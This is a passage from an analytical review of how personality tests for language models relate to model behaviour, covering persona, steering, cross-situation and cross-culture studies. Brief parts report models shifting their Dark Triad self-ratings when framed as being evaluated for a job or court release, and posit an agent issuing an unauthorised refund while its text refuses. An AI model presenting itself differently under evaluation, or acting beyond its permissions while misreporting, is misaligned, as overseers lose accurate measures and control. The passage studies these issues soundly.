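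Larger models did somewhat better. Across all associations, significant or not, the direction matched the human one 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B's rate was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also gave the models personas and used a statistical model to test whether they could detect a persona from the scores. A coefficient of zero means that a score carries no information about the persona. Self-rated agreeableness strongly predicted the agreeable persona, with coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4 across three prompt styles. The coefficients for sycophancy were between −0.05 and 0.32, and only some were significant. The self-regulation persona likewise raised self-rated self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

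The persona result is more convincing than the correlations. Much of the variation behind the correlations comes from repeated runs of the same model, which may differ by little more than chance. A model that was always equally agreeable, in both the questionnaire and the task, would show no correlation between them because neither score would vary. The personas produced large differences in self-ratings but hardly changed behaviour. Whether an agreeable person should change their mind about a moral dilemma because someone disagrees is debatable, though.

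### More specific questions, and human raters

Broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, so much of the same team tried narrower questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). The team asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular behaviour, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game.

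When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, which is about as high as in people. The best Big Five trait for each task reached only 0.06 to 0.07. (On stereotyping, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias were more biased.)

Much of this agreement depended on the model having its earlier answers in the same conversation. In separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Sycophantic behaviour in one kind of session was unrelated to that in the other, so the models had no stable sycophantic tendency that a questionnaire could predict. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall. Giving the models personas made their self-ratings steadier but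 did not restore the correlation with behaviour.

A test can even rank models in the wrong order. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established human tests of sexism, racism and morality. They compared the sexism scores with the wording of reference letters for men and women, and the racism scores with the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black and white users. The tests were related to one another as theory predicts, which is normally evidence that they are valid. But the sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with biased behaviour, so models that looked less prejudiced on the test tended to show more bias in the task. Perhaps developers had trained those models to reject openly prejudiced statements, which has little effect on the adjectives they choose in a letter.

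Contreras compared models' self-ratings with their behaviour in ordinary chat. The study turned the self-ratings into five scales designed for language models, such as verbosity and guardedness (how readily a model refuses or urges caution). The scales were very consistent internally, with alphas of at least 0.93. Then 151 people rated 300 of the models' replies to everyday requests. The self-ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average. The human ratings were only moderately reliable, but this limitation alone would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 or more.

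Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The closest match was on verbosity, at 0.40, but models' self-ratings on that trait were nearly unrelated to how many words they wrote.

AI judges can make a test's answers seem to match behaviour better than they do. On a scale of how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with three AI judges' assessments but only 0.18 with people's.

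### A scenario test for police officers

None of these studies compared TRAIT's answers with behaviour, and scenario tests could well do better than self-ratings. Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) make the clearest comparison in *Measure what Matters*. They built a situational judgment test, a format employers use to select staff. The respondent reads about a realistic problem at work and picks a response.

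Psychologists wrote 20 scenes from police work. Each has six reasonable responses, one for each trait in HEXACO, an alternative to the Big Five that adds honesty-humility. A language model then produced variants of the scenes that differed in urgency, threat, ambiguity and other features. Some responses suited more than one trait, which Yost and colleagues call "trait bleed". An AI judge rated how clearly each response fitted its trait, and any response that scored below the maximum was rewritten. TRAIT would benefit from a similar step, given items like the one about a party the night before a deadline.

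The scores mean something different from TRAIT's, however, because here the model must choose between traits. If it picks the agreeable response, it passes over the conscientious one, so a low score on one trait may mean only that the model favoured others.

The models, mainly the small Gemma 3 4B, answered as invented police officers with detailed life stories. Repeated runs gave very similar scores, with intraclass correlations above 0.86 for all six traits. (A value near 1 means that nearly all the variation comes from real differences between respondents rather than differences between runs.) The choice of response depended much more on the scene, which explained 38.9% of the variance, than on the officer's general tendencies, which explained 3.8%. The rest may include differences in how each officer responds to particular scenes, such as being patient with teenagers but short with drunk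 drivers.

Agreeableness scores on the scenario test correlated more strongly with results on EmoBench, a benchmark of emotional intelligence, than agreeableness scores on a HEXACO questionnaire did (0.70 versus 0.51). Yost and colleagues conclude that scenario tests predict behaviour better than questionnaires do.

The higher correlation with EmoBench is evidence that test answers match behaviour only if EmoBench measures behaviour, and it is hard to learn what a model would do from a benchmark with right answers. EmoBench rewards a model for understanding feelings and choosing a suitable response to them. A skilled con artist would do well on it, so a high score doesn't show how a model would treat people. EmoBench also has models choose between actions in a described situation, as the scenario test does, so some of the higher correlation may come from the shared format.

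Another result supports this doubt. Officers who scored high on honesty-humility tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. This would be surprising if both measured honest conduct, but less so if TruthfulQA mostly measures knowledge. A benchmark is better evidence of conduct when the model has to write the reply or take the action, and when the task resembles the intended use. For both reasons, a set of real complaints would be a better criterion than EmoBench.

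### Changing a trait inside the model

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used TRAIT in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They altered the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to reason before it answers. They then looked at what changed, rather than correlating scores with behaviour.

The experiment started with 500 pairs of sentences per trait, each pair describing the same situation but giving opposite reactions. For example, when a boss is waiting for a project, one person organises the work to meet the deadline and the other puts it off. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, showed which features were active mainly for one kind of reaction. The conscientiousness feature was active in 347 of the conscientious sentences and 31 of the careless ones. After the sentences were paraphrased, the figures were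 349 and 20, so the feature was not just responding to particular words.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened or reversed one feature per trait while the model answered TRAIT's Big Five questions. The model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an option. A program extracted the choice and marked incoherent or unusable answers as invalid. Each trait score below is the percentage of valid answers that were high.

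| Trait | Score, unmodified | Score, feature up | Score, feature down | Valid answers, up / down (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 52.1 | 54.4 | 51.6 | 95.1 / 94.7 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.0 | 90.4 | 82.9 | 96.1 / 98.5 |
| Extraversion | 44.6 | 66.1 | 39.7 | 98.5 / 97.2 |
| Agreeableness | 70.5 | 78.5 | 62.8 | 94.2 / 99.4 |
| Neuroticism | 21.2 | 44.1 | 10.2 | 96.1 / 94.4 |

The unmodified model gave valid answers 96 to 98% of the time, so the changes did little damage. Extraversion and neuroticism moved the most. Openness changed so little that chance could explain it, and a persona prompt moved that trait much further, to 61.6 and 40.3.

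The valid-answer rate matters because a score can look high even when most of the answers are missing. Contrastive activation addition, another way of altering the model's activity, raised neuroticism to 92.9, but only 14.1% of the answers were valid. The score over all questions could be anywhere from 13 to 99, depending on how the missing answers would have turned out. But the method worked well for agreeableness, where it had a larger effect than the feature and at least 98.7% of answers were valid.

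To test behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used SocialEval, a benchmark of interpersonal abilities based on social scripts. Strengthening the extraversion feature improved expressive skill and perspective taking but worsened detail management. More agreeableness, compared with less, improved anger management and ethical competence but hurt performance on several tasks that require getting things done. More neuroticism weakened goal regulation and rule following but improved creative skill and the capacity for social warmth.

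This is some of the best evidence that TRAIT answers are connected to anything else, because one internal change affected both the test and a separate set of tasks. But SocialEval is scored by accuracy, so it has the same weakness as EmoBench. With so many abilities, some of the changes would also match findings about people by chance. The experiment also doesn't show whether an unmodified model that scores 70 for agreeableness treats people better than one that scores 60.

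### Reading a low Dark Triad score

A low score for psychopathy or Machiavellianism is reassuring only if it stays low when the setting changes. Popa and colleagues tested this by putting different introductions before the same TRAIT questions, without telling the model how to answer. The neutral introduction said that the model's answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Two others gave it a reason to look good, either as a candidate for a job at a psychological treatment centre or as someone whose release a court was considering. Two more gave it a reason to look bad, either as a candidate to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees or as someone whom a court might send to treatment instead of prison if they showed signs of impairment.

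Most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism when they had a reason to look good, especially in the job setting. When they had a reason to look bad, most scored higher in the job setting, while the court setting had mixed effects. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, and most models' scores were already almost as low as possible. Mistral Large 3, which had started relatively high, scored much lower in both settings that rewarded looking good. A tester who used only those settings would have missed the difference between it and the other models.

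The researchers then made the instructions explicit, telling the models in the job setting to "project a ruthless strategic profile". Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 points in most models, and psychopathy scores also rose sharply in several. In the explicit court setting, GPT-4.1 gave no usable answer 37 to 61% of the time, but its remaining answers showed some of the largest increases.

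A low score describes the answers a model gives under one set of instructions. The model may still give the dark answers under others, such as a company's system prompt for a ruthless negotiator. High scores under a role-play prompt aren't evidence of a hidden dark character, since these models are trained to follow instructions to play a role. "Faking" is also a loose term here, because a prompt about painful restructuring may change which advice seems appropriate without any attempt to deceive.

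### Checks to run before relying on a score

Suppose the shop from the beginning of this section is choosing between models and notices that one has a TRAIT agreeableness score of 85 and another 75. Before it treats the gap as a forecast of how they will handle complaints, it should run these checks:

1. Write down the predicted behaviour so that someone could observe it, for example "replies politely to an insult and does not promise a refund that the rules forbid". The check fails if the staff can't agree on what would count. An agreeable model might be expected to give in to the customer or to stay calm while refusing, and the score can't settle which.

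2. Repeat the test with the options in a different order and with another instruction template, and count the invalid answers. If the models change places, the gap is too unstable to use. If many answers are missing, work out the lowest and highest scores they could have produced. When those ranges overlap, the test hasn't separated the models.

3. Add the system prompt that the shop will actually use, then try one that mentions an evaluation. A shift of 15 points in one model, when the gap between the two is only 10, means that the prompt matters more than the choice of model.

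4. Take some of the test's scenes and remove the options. Ask for advice in one version, and in another let the model reply directly to the person in the scene. Failure here looks like a model that recommends patience to others and is curt when it writes the reply itself.

5. Collect replies to realistic complaints in new conversations, with no test questions in them, and repeat each complaint several times. If a model is patient on one run and rude on the next, it has no steady behaviour for a score to predict.

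6. Have people rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them or how it scored. If the raters can't agree with one another, the criterion needs work before anyone blames the test. AI judges can help with volume, but only after their ratings match those of people on a sample.

7. Where the model can issue refunds or change orders, compare the log of its actions with its text. A polite refusal followed by an unauthorised refund is a failure that neither TRAIT nor a reader of the chat would detect.

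8. After adding a persona or retraining the model, repeat the complaints as well as the test. If the agreeableness score rises and the replies stay the same, the change has affected only the test.

Even if all of this goes well, two or three models are too few to show that TRAIT scores predict behaviour in general. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The shop doesn't need that correlation, because the checks will have given it rated replies to real complaints, and it should use those to choose the model.

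## Checking whether traits hold across situations

To test whether a trait holds across situations, researchers have to put the same model in several scenes and compare its answers. TRAIT allows a rough version of this because it has five scenes for each personality description.

### Five scenes for one description

For eight models, Lee and colleagues counted how often the five answers to each description all fell on the same side (all high or all low), split four to one, or split three to two. The share of descriptions with five matching answers ranges from 11.7% for agreeableness to 61.2% for narcissism. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that narcissism is a stable trait in these models or that agreeableness depends on the situation.

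However, the share of matching answers depends heavily on the average score. Suppose a model gives the high answer to a share *p* of a trait's questions, and that scenes from the same description are no more alike than any other scenes. All five answers then match with probability *p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵ and split three to two with probability 10*p*²(1 − *p*)². The models averaged about 41 for extraversion and 86 for conscientiousness, so the chance figures for 40% and 85% are a fair comparison.

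| | All five match (%) | Four to one (%) | Three to two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, if 40% of answers are high | 9 | 34 | 58 |
| Extraversion, observed | 13.9 | 32.9 | 53.1 |
| Chance, if 85% of answers are high | 44 | 39 | 16 |
| Conscientiousness, observed | 46.4 | 34.7 | 19.0 |

The models gave five matching answers about three times as often for conscientiousness as for extraversion, mostly because they chose the conscientious option nearly every time. Random answers with the same strong bias toward one option would also match often, so the rate of matching answers can't show on its own that a trait is stable or depends on context.

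The next table extends the comparison to all eight traits. We calculated the chance figures separately for each of nine models from their published scores, then averaged them. Lee and colleagues do not name the eight models behind their counts, so we should expect only a rough match.

| Trait | All five match, observed (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 24.9 | 12 |
| Conscientiousness | 46.4 | 50 |
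| Extraversion | 13.9 | 11 |
| Agreeableness | 11.7 | 24 |
| Neuroticism | 19.4 | 20 |
| Machiavellianism | 42.6 | 37 |
| Narcissism | 61.2 | 41 |
| Psychopathy | 28.1 | 54 |

Four traits are within six points of chance. Agreeableness and psychopathy are far below it, which is hard to explain. If some descriptions tended to get high answers and others low ones, the five answers would match more often than chance.

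The labels in the published table may be mixed up. Swapping openness and agreeableness would make both fit almost exactly, and swapping psychopathy and narcissism would bring those two closer. But Lee and colleagues repeat the agreeableness and narcissism figures in their text, and a different set of models could also explain some of the gaps. Anyone making a claim about one of these four traits should recalculate the counts from the raw answers.

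Averages over the whole Big Five avoid this problem. When five answers split four to one, 4 of the 10 pairs differ, and when they split three to two, 6 do. By this count, two scenes from the same Big Five description got different answers 39% of the time on average. Based on the models' scores, two scenes picked at random from the whole trait would also get different answers about 39% of the time. So if we already know a model's extraversion score, knowing that it recommends company in one scene about sociable hobbies hardly helps predict its answer in another.

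Rewording a scene changed only 24.5% of the answers. Reversing the order of the options changed more, but TRAIT's scoring averages over two orders. For the Dark Triad traits, a new scene changed 28% of the answers, while rewording changed 16.8%. If both sets of figures come from the same eight models, changing the scene has an effect beyond the noise from rewording.

That still leaves open whether different models react to the scenes differently. If they all react alike, a single average still ranks them correctly.

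### One persona in four conversations

Han and colleagues, in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, compared situations with different social purposes. They gave a model a short persona that was high or low in one of the Big Five, such as "You are an introverted person: reserved, quiet, and reflective". This model then talked to a second one that had no persona, in four kinds of conversation:

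- In the ice-breaking task, the partner asks three casual questions, for example about free time.
- In the negotiation, the model is a buyer who wants a refund, and the partner is a seller who wants a bad review removed.
- In the survival task, the two decide which of five artworks to rescue first from a burning museum. They start with opposite rankings and have to agree on one.
- In the empathy task, the partner confides something painful, such as failing a certification exam again.

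Han and colleagues measured the model's language in three ways. They counted words with LIWC and ran a classifier on each utterance without its context. They also gave a language model a description of the task and had it rate the speaker's traits from 1 to 5.

The word counts hardly changed between tasks. Highly agreeable speakers scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four tasks, and disagreeable speakers scored 4.6 or 4.7. This is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that the refund disputes had a negative tone and the ice-breaking chats a cheerful one.

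The other two measures did vary with the task, but in different ways. The classifier distinguished high from low personas best in ice-breaking and less well in negotiation and the survival task. The AI judge's scores separated them most clearly in ice-breaking and the survival task, and less clearly in negotiation and empathy. Whether the survival task appears to reveal personality therefore depends on the scorer. The judge may also have recognised the wording of the personas, since its instructions define high agreeableness as "kind, cooperative, empathetic" and all three words appear in the agreeable persona.

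Han and colleagues also recorded how often the two speakers reached an agreement, in percent:

| Persona | Negotiation, high | Negotiation, low | Survival, high | Survival, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Conscientiousness | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Extraversion | 10 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| Agreeableness | 20 | 0 | 90 | 70 |
| Neuroticism | 0 | 10 | 90 | 30 |

Every figure is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten dialogues per cell, although Han and colleagues do not give the number. If there were ten, agreeable buyers settled two disputes and disagreeable buyers none. That difference could easily be chance, as could the gap between 90% and 50% for openness. Only the gap for neuroticism in the survival task would be statistically significant. A gap that large would occur by chance in about one in 50 comparisons, and the table contains ten comparisons, so it could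 also be chance.

The neuroticism results are also strange. In the survival task, the anxious personas agreed three times as often as the calm ones. In the word counts, the anxious personas used fewer negative emotion words, whereas Li and colleagues found the opposite in BIG5-CHAT. Perhaps "high" and "low" are reversed in parts of the published results.

Averaged over all personas, the speakers agreed in 7% of the negotiations and 65% of the survival tasks. This difference isn't evidence about personality, because a refund dispute is harder to settle than a ranking of paintings, whoever is talking.

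Concessions are more informative than agreements because they come in degrees. In the negotiation, Han and colleagues measured how far the buyer's demand had fallen from a full refund. By the final turns, highly agreeable buyers had given up more than 40%, and disagreeable ones less than 10%. In the survival task, they added up how many places each artwork had moved from the model's original ranking. Adopting the partner's ranking completely would give a total of 12. Agreeable personas reached 6 or 7, while disagreeable ones stayed below 3.

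The agreeable persona conceded more than the disagreeable one in both an angry dispute and a friendly joint decision, so the difference between them held across situations, at least for this trait and these two tasks.

Han and colleagues emphasise the variation instead. Drawing on Whole Trait Theory, they argue that the model adapts to social goals much as a person does, and that its shifts are coherent rather than random. To support this, they would need to show that the same pattern returns when they reword the persona or replace the refund dispute with another, and that people show a similar pattern in the same four tasks. The study includes neither comparison, though Han and colleagues say they plan to use human conversations in future work.

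There are simpler explanations for the results. A chat about hobbies offers more chances to sound outgoing than an argument about a refund. Developers also train chat models to be kind to unhappy users, so a model given a cold persona may still respond kindly when its partner has just failed an exam, which would look like tactful adaptation. These explanations are hard to check because Han and colleagues do not say which model they used.

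### Retaking a questionnaire after an imagined divorce

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers more situations but relies on self-ratings. It includes six places (a bar, a restaurant, a campus, home, a vehicle and work) and six life events (childbirth, divorce, a new relationship, marriage, graduation and unemployment). The researchers gave models the NEO-FFI, a Big Five questionnaire, before and after describing a situation, and collected 39,240 trait records. Scores for each trait range from 12 to 60.

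PTCBench measures how a model describes itself while imagining an event such as a divorce. The second prompt tells the model to immerse itself in the situation and says that the place and the event might influence its reactions. It also shows the model its earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, then asks it to retake the test. A person given these instructions would probably guess that their answers were supposed to change.

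The baseline prompt contains none of this, so some of the shift may come from the instructions rather than the event. Yu and colleagues could have tested this with a trivial event, such as buying a kettle.

They tested four models and two agent frameworks, which are software that runs a model as part of a larger system. These are some of the largest shifts they describe:

| System | Change in trait score |
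|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Extraversion up by as much as 9.3 points after a new relationship or marriage |
| GPT-4o-mini | After divorce, extraversion down 10.3, agreeableness down 5.6 and neuroticism up 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | After divorce, conscientiousness and agreeableness down more than 12 and neuroticism up more than 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Neuroticism up by as much as 17.9 after divorce or unemployment |
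| CAMEL (agent framework) | Conscientiousness and extraversion down about 4 to 6 in most places |
| AutoGen (agent framework) | Conscientiousness down nearly 20 in several places |

Both frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini. When that model took the test on its own, its conscientiousness score typically fell by only about 2 points where it fell at all. The much larger drop in AutoGen must therefore come from the software around the model, perhaps from its system prompt or how it passes on the conversation.

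Some of these shifts contradict the study's tables. Yu and colleagues standardise each shift by dividing it by a standard deviation, and the summary table gives Claude's average standardised change after divorce as 0.07. In the detailed table, Claude's neuroticism falls slightly after divorce, with a standardised change of −0.098, but in the text, it rises by more than 14 points. Conscientiousness rises slightly in the table but falls by more than 12 points in the text.

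The same table has a more serious problem. It also lists changes that earlier studies found in people, and each of Claude's 30 figures equals the human figure multiplied by a fixed number for that trait, apart from rounding. The factor is 1.3 for openness and agreeableness, 1.4 for conscientiousness, and 1.5 for extraversion and neuroticism. The figures for GPT-OSS follow the same pattern, with larger factors. Real measurements would not track human data this closely, so neither column is usable as evidence until Yu and colleagues explain the pattern.

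The results for places have similar faults. In the detailed table, every coefficient is smaller than its standard error, so no place has a detectable effect. The extraversion coefficient for Gemini in a vehicle is −0.17, but the text describes increases of up to 10 points. The standard errors for Gemini and GPT-OSS are identical in all 30 cells.

The event results for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are more believable, because the text and the table agree on the direction of the changes. After divorce, GPT-4o-mini's traits shifted by an average of 1.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 in people. Yu and colleagues conclude that models react in roughly the same direction as people but far too strongly.

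The standard deviations in that comparison probably measure different things. In human studies, the standard deviation usually reflects how much people differ from one another. Here it seems to reflect how much repeated runs of one model differ, which is very little. This would explain how Gemini's extraversion could fall by 18.5 standard deviations after a divorce, an implausibly large change for a person.

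Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini preset trait levels. It scored 52.5 on extraversion when the preset was high and 20.9 when it was low. According to the table, a divorce lowered the score by 3.3 points in the high presets and by 0.7 in the low ones, though the text reports the second change as an increase. The gap between the high and low presets was about ten times the larger of these drops.

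They infer that high presets restrain change and low presets amplify it. But a score near the end of a scale can move far in only one direction. Neuroticism fell by 2.7 points from a high preset of 55.1 and rose by 6.2 from a low preset of 13.5, which is just above the minimum. Random changes in a few answers would also push both scores towards the middle.

Yu and colleagues report that models have a stable personality under neutral conditions. But they automatically reran trials whose repeated results agreed too little, so some of that stability comes from the method.

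### One persona in essays, posts and chat

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, varied the task while keeping the persona the same. They gave five open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.3 70B, personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political views. The models filled in questionnaires, wrote essays and social media posts, answered single questions and held short conversations. The researchers ran everything five times. GPT-4o judged which characteristics each text expressed, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on a sample of 100 (kappa 0.68).

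To measure consistency, Reusens and colleagues used entropy, which shows how evenly the judge's labels are spread:

entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log *n*

P(x) is the share of texts with label *x*, and *n* is the number of possible labels. Entropy is 0 if all of a persona's texts get the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly divided. With two labels split nine to one, it is about 0.47.

For personas defined by Big Five traits, entropy averaged 0.25 in Qwen 2.5 32B, 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.38 in the smaller Ministral 8B. In Llama 3.3 70B, happiness was easier to maintain, at 0.07, and political views were harder, at 0.40. Careless and hostile personas were among the hardest to maintain, which Reusens and colleagues attribute to the models' tendency to give socially desirable answers.

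The models were most consistent in questionnaires, essays and social media posts, and least consistent when they answered single questions. A second turn of conversation made them slightly more consistent. In chat, the models were not significantly more consistent on the characteristics in their persona than on ones that nobody had mentioned. A developer who checks a persona with a questionnaire may therefore overestimate how reliably the model will express it in conversation.

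Some of this inconsistency comes from replies that don't reveal the attribute being measured. Reusens and colleagues treat a neutral text as if its label were random, so a reply about music that gives no hint of the speaker's politics raises the entropy. A person with firm political views might well give the same reply.

The five tasks also differ more in format than in social situation. Writing an essay and answering a question about musical taste both let the model present itself, and neither requires it to refuse a refund or comfort someone. The study is good evidence that a persona doesn't carry over evenly across response formats, but it doesn't test whether an agreeable persona stays agreeable in an argument.

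Prompting a model to adopt a persona usually moves it in the intended direction. In both tasks where Han and colleagues measured concessions, the agreeable persona conceded more than the disagreeable one. How strongly a persona shows varies with the task, and it may hardly show in ordinary chat. It is still unknown whether this variation resembles how people adapt to different situations.

### The character of a model without a persona

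Most companies use a model without giving it a Big Five profile, so they need to know its default character. Reusens and colleagues looked at traits that a persona left unspecified, such as the agreeableness of a model told only to be an engineer. Unless a stereotype interfered, the models tended to come across as happy, conscientious, agreeable, open and low in neuroticism.

This fits the TRAIT results, where aligned models also score high in agreeableness and conscientiousness. But the evidence is indirect, because the models were always playing a persona and stereotypes interfered. Sad personas seemed more introverted and less conscientious than happy ones, and all the occupational personas except the economist seemed extraverted.

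A shared default also doesn't help anyone choose between models. If every model is pleasant in every situation, they need to know whether one becomes less pleasant than the others in a particular kind of scene. To find that out, researchers must separate a model's reaction to a specific scene from its general tendency, from the reaction all models share, and from noise.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did this with single words. They had ten open models without personas rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral a word is, five times each. They then divided each rating into parts:

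rating = overall mean + word effect + model effect + model-by-word effect + noise

The word effect is the judgement of a word that all models share. The model effect is a model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. The model-by-word effect is a model's reliable tendency to rate a particular word higher or lower than the other two effects predict. If the words were scenes, the model-by-word effect would capture a model that haggles harder than the other models but is the most timid of them when comforting people.

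The shared judgement accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average and the model-by-word effect for 16.9%. General tendencies and noise made up the rest. The model-by-word effect ranged from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's peculiarities on one scale were also easier to predict from its own peculiarities on the other scales than from other models', so they form a recognisable pattern.

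Kriegmair and Wulff suggest that ratings of so many words reveal how a model would evaluate virtually any situation. That seems too optimistic, since the word "refund" is a much simpler stimulus than an angry customer asking for a refund. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the peculiarities persist in context and whether they predict behaviour.

Their five repetitions also used the same prompt for each scale. If a model responds oddly to a word only because of how the prompt phrases the question, that response counts as part of its individuality. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wording, item and repetition as separate sources of variance, but it concerns benchmarks in general rather than personality.

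*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) looked for the effect of situations inside Qwen and Llama models by examining artificial neurons associated with the Big Five. The neurons' activity changed with the topic of the question, and the largest differences between topics within one trait were about as big as the differences between traits. Similar topics produced similar activity, which the study takes as a sign that the variation is systematic.

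That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the model's personality changes with the topic. Neurons that respond partly to the topic would produce the same result even if the model's answers were equally conscientious on every topic.

Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing opposite reactions to the same situation. Their features also shifted TRAIT scores, which suggests that some trait-related features have effects beyond the scenes used to find them. However, a feature that makes a model much warmer when consoling someone but no different when negotiating could produce the same average shift.

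Large variation across situations would be normal even in people. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored people's posts on 26 psychological dimensions and found that 26 to 28% of the variance came from stable differences between the writers, while the other 72 to 74% came from differences among each person's own posts.

The study rules out noise partly because all 26 dimensions gave similar figures, but a method equally noisy on every dimension would also give similar figures. The 72 to 74% is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much people's writing varies with context.

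No comparable figure exists for the default character of language models. In TRAIT's data, a new scene changes more answers than a new wording does, and Kriegmair and Wulff show that models have stable peculiarities at the level of words. None of these studies tested several models without personas in the same classes of situation, with several scenes per class and several wordings per scene. Until someone does, we can't say whether a model that seems more agreeable than another on average is also more agreeable in a refund dispute.

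## Checking whether traits hold across cultures

A model that is warm with users in Ohio may come across differently in Riyadh. To study such differences, Dey and colleagues built CulturalPersonas, a benchmark of everyday scenes from six countries, and compared models' scores with the scores of people from each country. To judge that comparison, we need to know how and how much people differ between countries.

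### National averages

Schmitt, Allik and colleagues (2007), in *The Geographic Distribution of Big Five Personality Traits*, gave the Big Five Inventory (BFI) to 17,837 people in 56 nations, using 28 translations. The statements fell into the same five groups in every major region, although they matched the American pattern less closely in parts of Asia. National averages differed, but nationality explained 3% of the variance in extraversion and 9% in agreeableness and conscientiousness, so nearly all the variation was between people from the same country.

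For *Personality Profiles of Cultures* (2005), McCrae and Terracciano had students from 51 cultures rate someone they knew instead of themselves. The cultures with the highest and lowest extraversion were only about one standard deviation apart. Extraversion can also differ a good deal between places within a country. San Francisco State University's average fell in the middle of the 51 cultures, while the University of Iowa's was higher than all of them.

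Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017) report an even smaller estimate in *Personality traits across countries*. They analysed data from 130,602 people in 22 countries who had taken the 120-item IPIP-NEO online, and found that country explained less than 2% of the variance.

Studies also disagree about which countries score high. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) compares two of the largest, which have 36 nations in common. The correlation between their national averages was highest for extraversion and conscientiousness, at 0.4, and was as low as about 0.2 for other traits.

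Some of the averages in the 56-nation study are hard to believe. Japan had one of the lowest scores for conscientiousness, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo one of the highest. Schmitt and colleagues leave open whether the difference is real or a measurement problem. People may judge themselves by local standards, in which case a punctual person surrounded by even more punctual people would report being careless.

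### A trait's level and its expression

If people in one country are more agreeable on average than people in another, a test should give them higher average scores. If the two groups are equally agreeable but show it differently, the test should count different acts as agreeable in each country and give both groups the same average score.

A scoring key written for one country might mark a considerate person from another as unreliable. In the first country, a considerate person might turn down an invitation by saying "Sorry, I can't". In the second, an equally considerate person might say "I'll do my best to come", which everyone there understands as a no.

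Questionnaire averages are mainly evidence about trait levels in each culture. Some results hint that the traits also relate differently to other characteristics across cultures. In the 56-nation study, extraversion correlated with self-esteem at 0.43 in Western Europe but only 0.14 in South America. Perhaps extraverts behave differently in the two regions, but a less accurate translation of the questionnaire would also lower the correlation.

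The objection that Dey and colleagues raise against TRAIT and BIG5-CHAT is about expression, but their main measurement is about levels.

### How CulturalPersonas works

The six countries are Brazil, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the United States. For each one, Dey and colleagues took these steps:

1. They collected 30 highly cited academic articles on the country's culture. GPT-4o retrieved passages from them and wrote ten cultural norms.
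2. GPT-4o wrote ten everyday scenarios for each norm.
3. It wrote five questions for each scenario, one for each Big Five trait.
4. It wrote five answers to each question, ranging from a very high level of the trait (scored 5) to a low one (scored 1).

This gives 500 questions per country and 3,000 in total. GPT-4o also checked its own work and rewrote items that failed.

For each country, two students who had grown up there then reviewed all ten norms, ten of the scenarios and 50 of the questions. They agreed at least 90% of the time on whether a norm was representative. They also judged whether the answers ran from more of the trait to less. This step bears most directly on how a trait is expressed, because it lets a local reader reject the scoring key, but it covered only one question in ten.

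One scenario is based on the Brazilian norm of *jeitinho*, a knack for improvised solutions. Lucas is on his way to an important meeting when he escapes a traffic jam through side streets and comes across a street festival. Stopping to explore counts as high openness, and sticking to the route counts as low. The scene is recognisably Brazilian, but the choice could just as well reflect conscientiousness, as in TRAIT's question about a show the night before a deadline.

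Other items have little local content. In a Saudi one, an engineer called Ahmed is invited to a large family gathering with a long working week ahead. The answers range from great enthusiasm to preferring a rest, and with a different name the question would work equally well in Ohio. The paper gives an answer to an Indian question about family dinners as the norm behind this item. This appears to be a copying error, so it is worth checking the dataset for similar ones before using the benchmark.

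### Measuring the distance from a population

Dey and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They told each model to imagine being someone "born and raised in" the country and to follow many of its traditions, two of which the prompt named. For each question, they sampled an answer from the probabilities the model gave the options. They then scored the whole test and repeated the process until they had as many simulated respondents as real ones.

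The real respondents came from Johnson's IPIP-NEO data. To compare the two groups, Dey and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the scores in one group to turn it into the other. For two groups of equal size, the calculation is simple. Sort both sets of scores, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on, and average the differences:

| | Scores | Average | Distance from the people |
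|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | |
| Model C | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1 |
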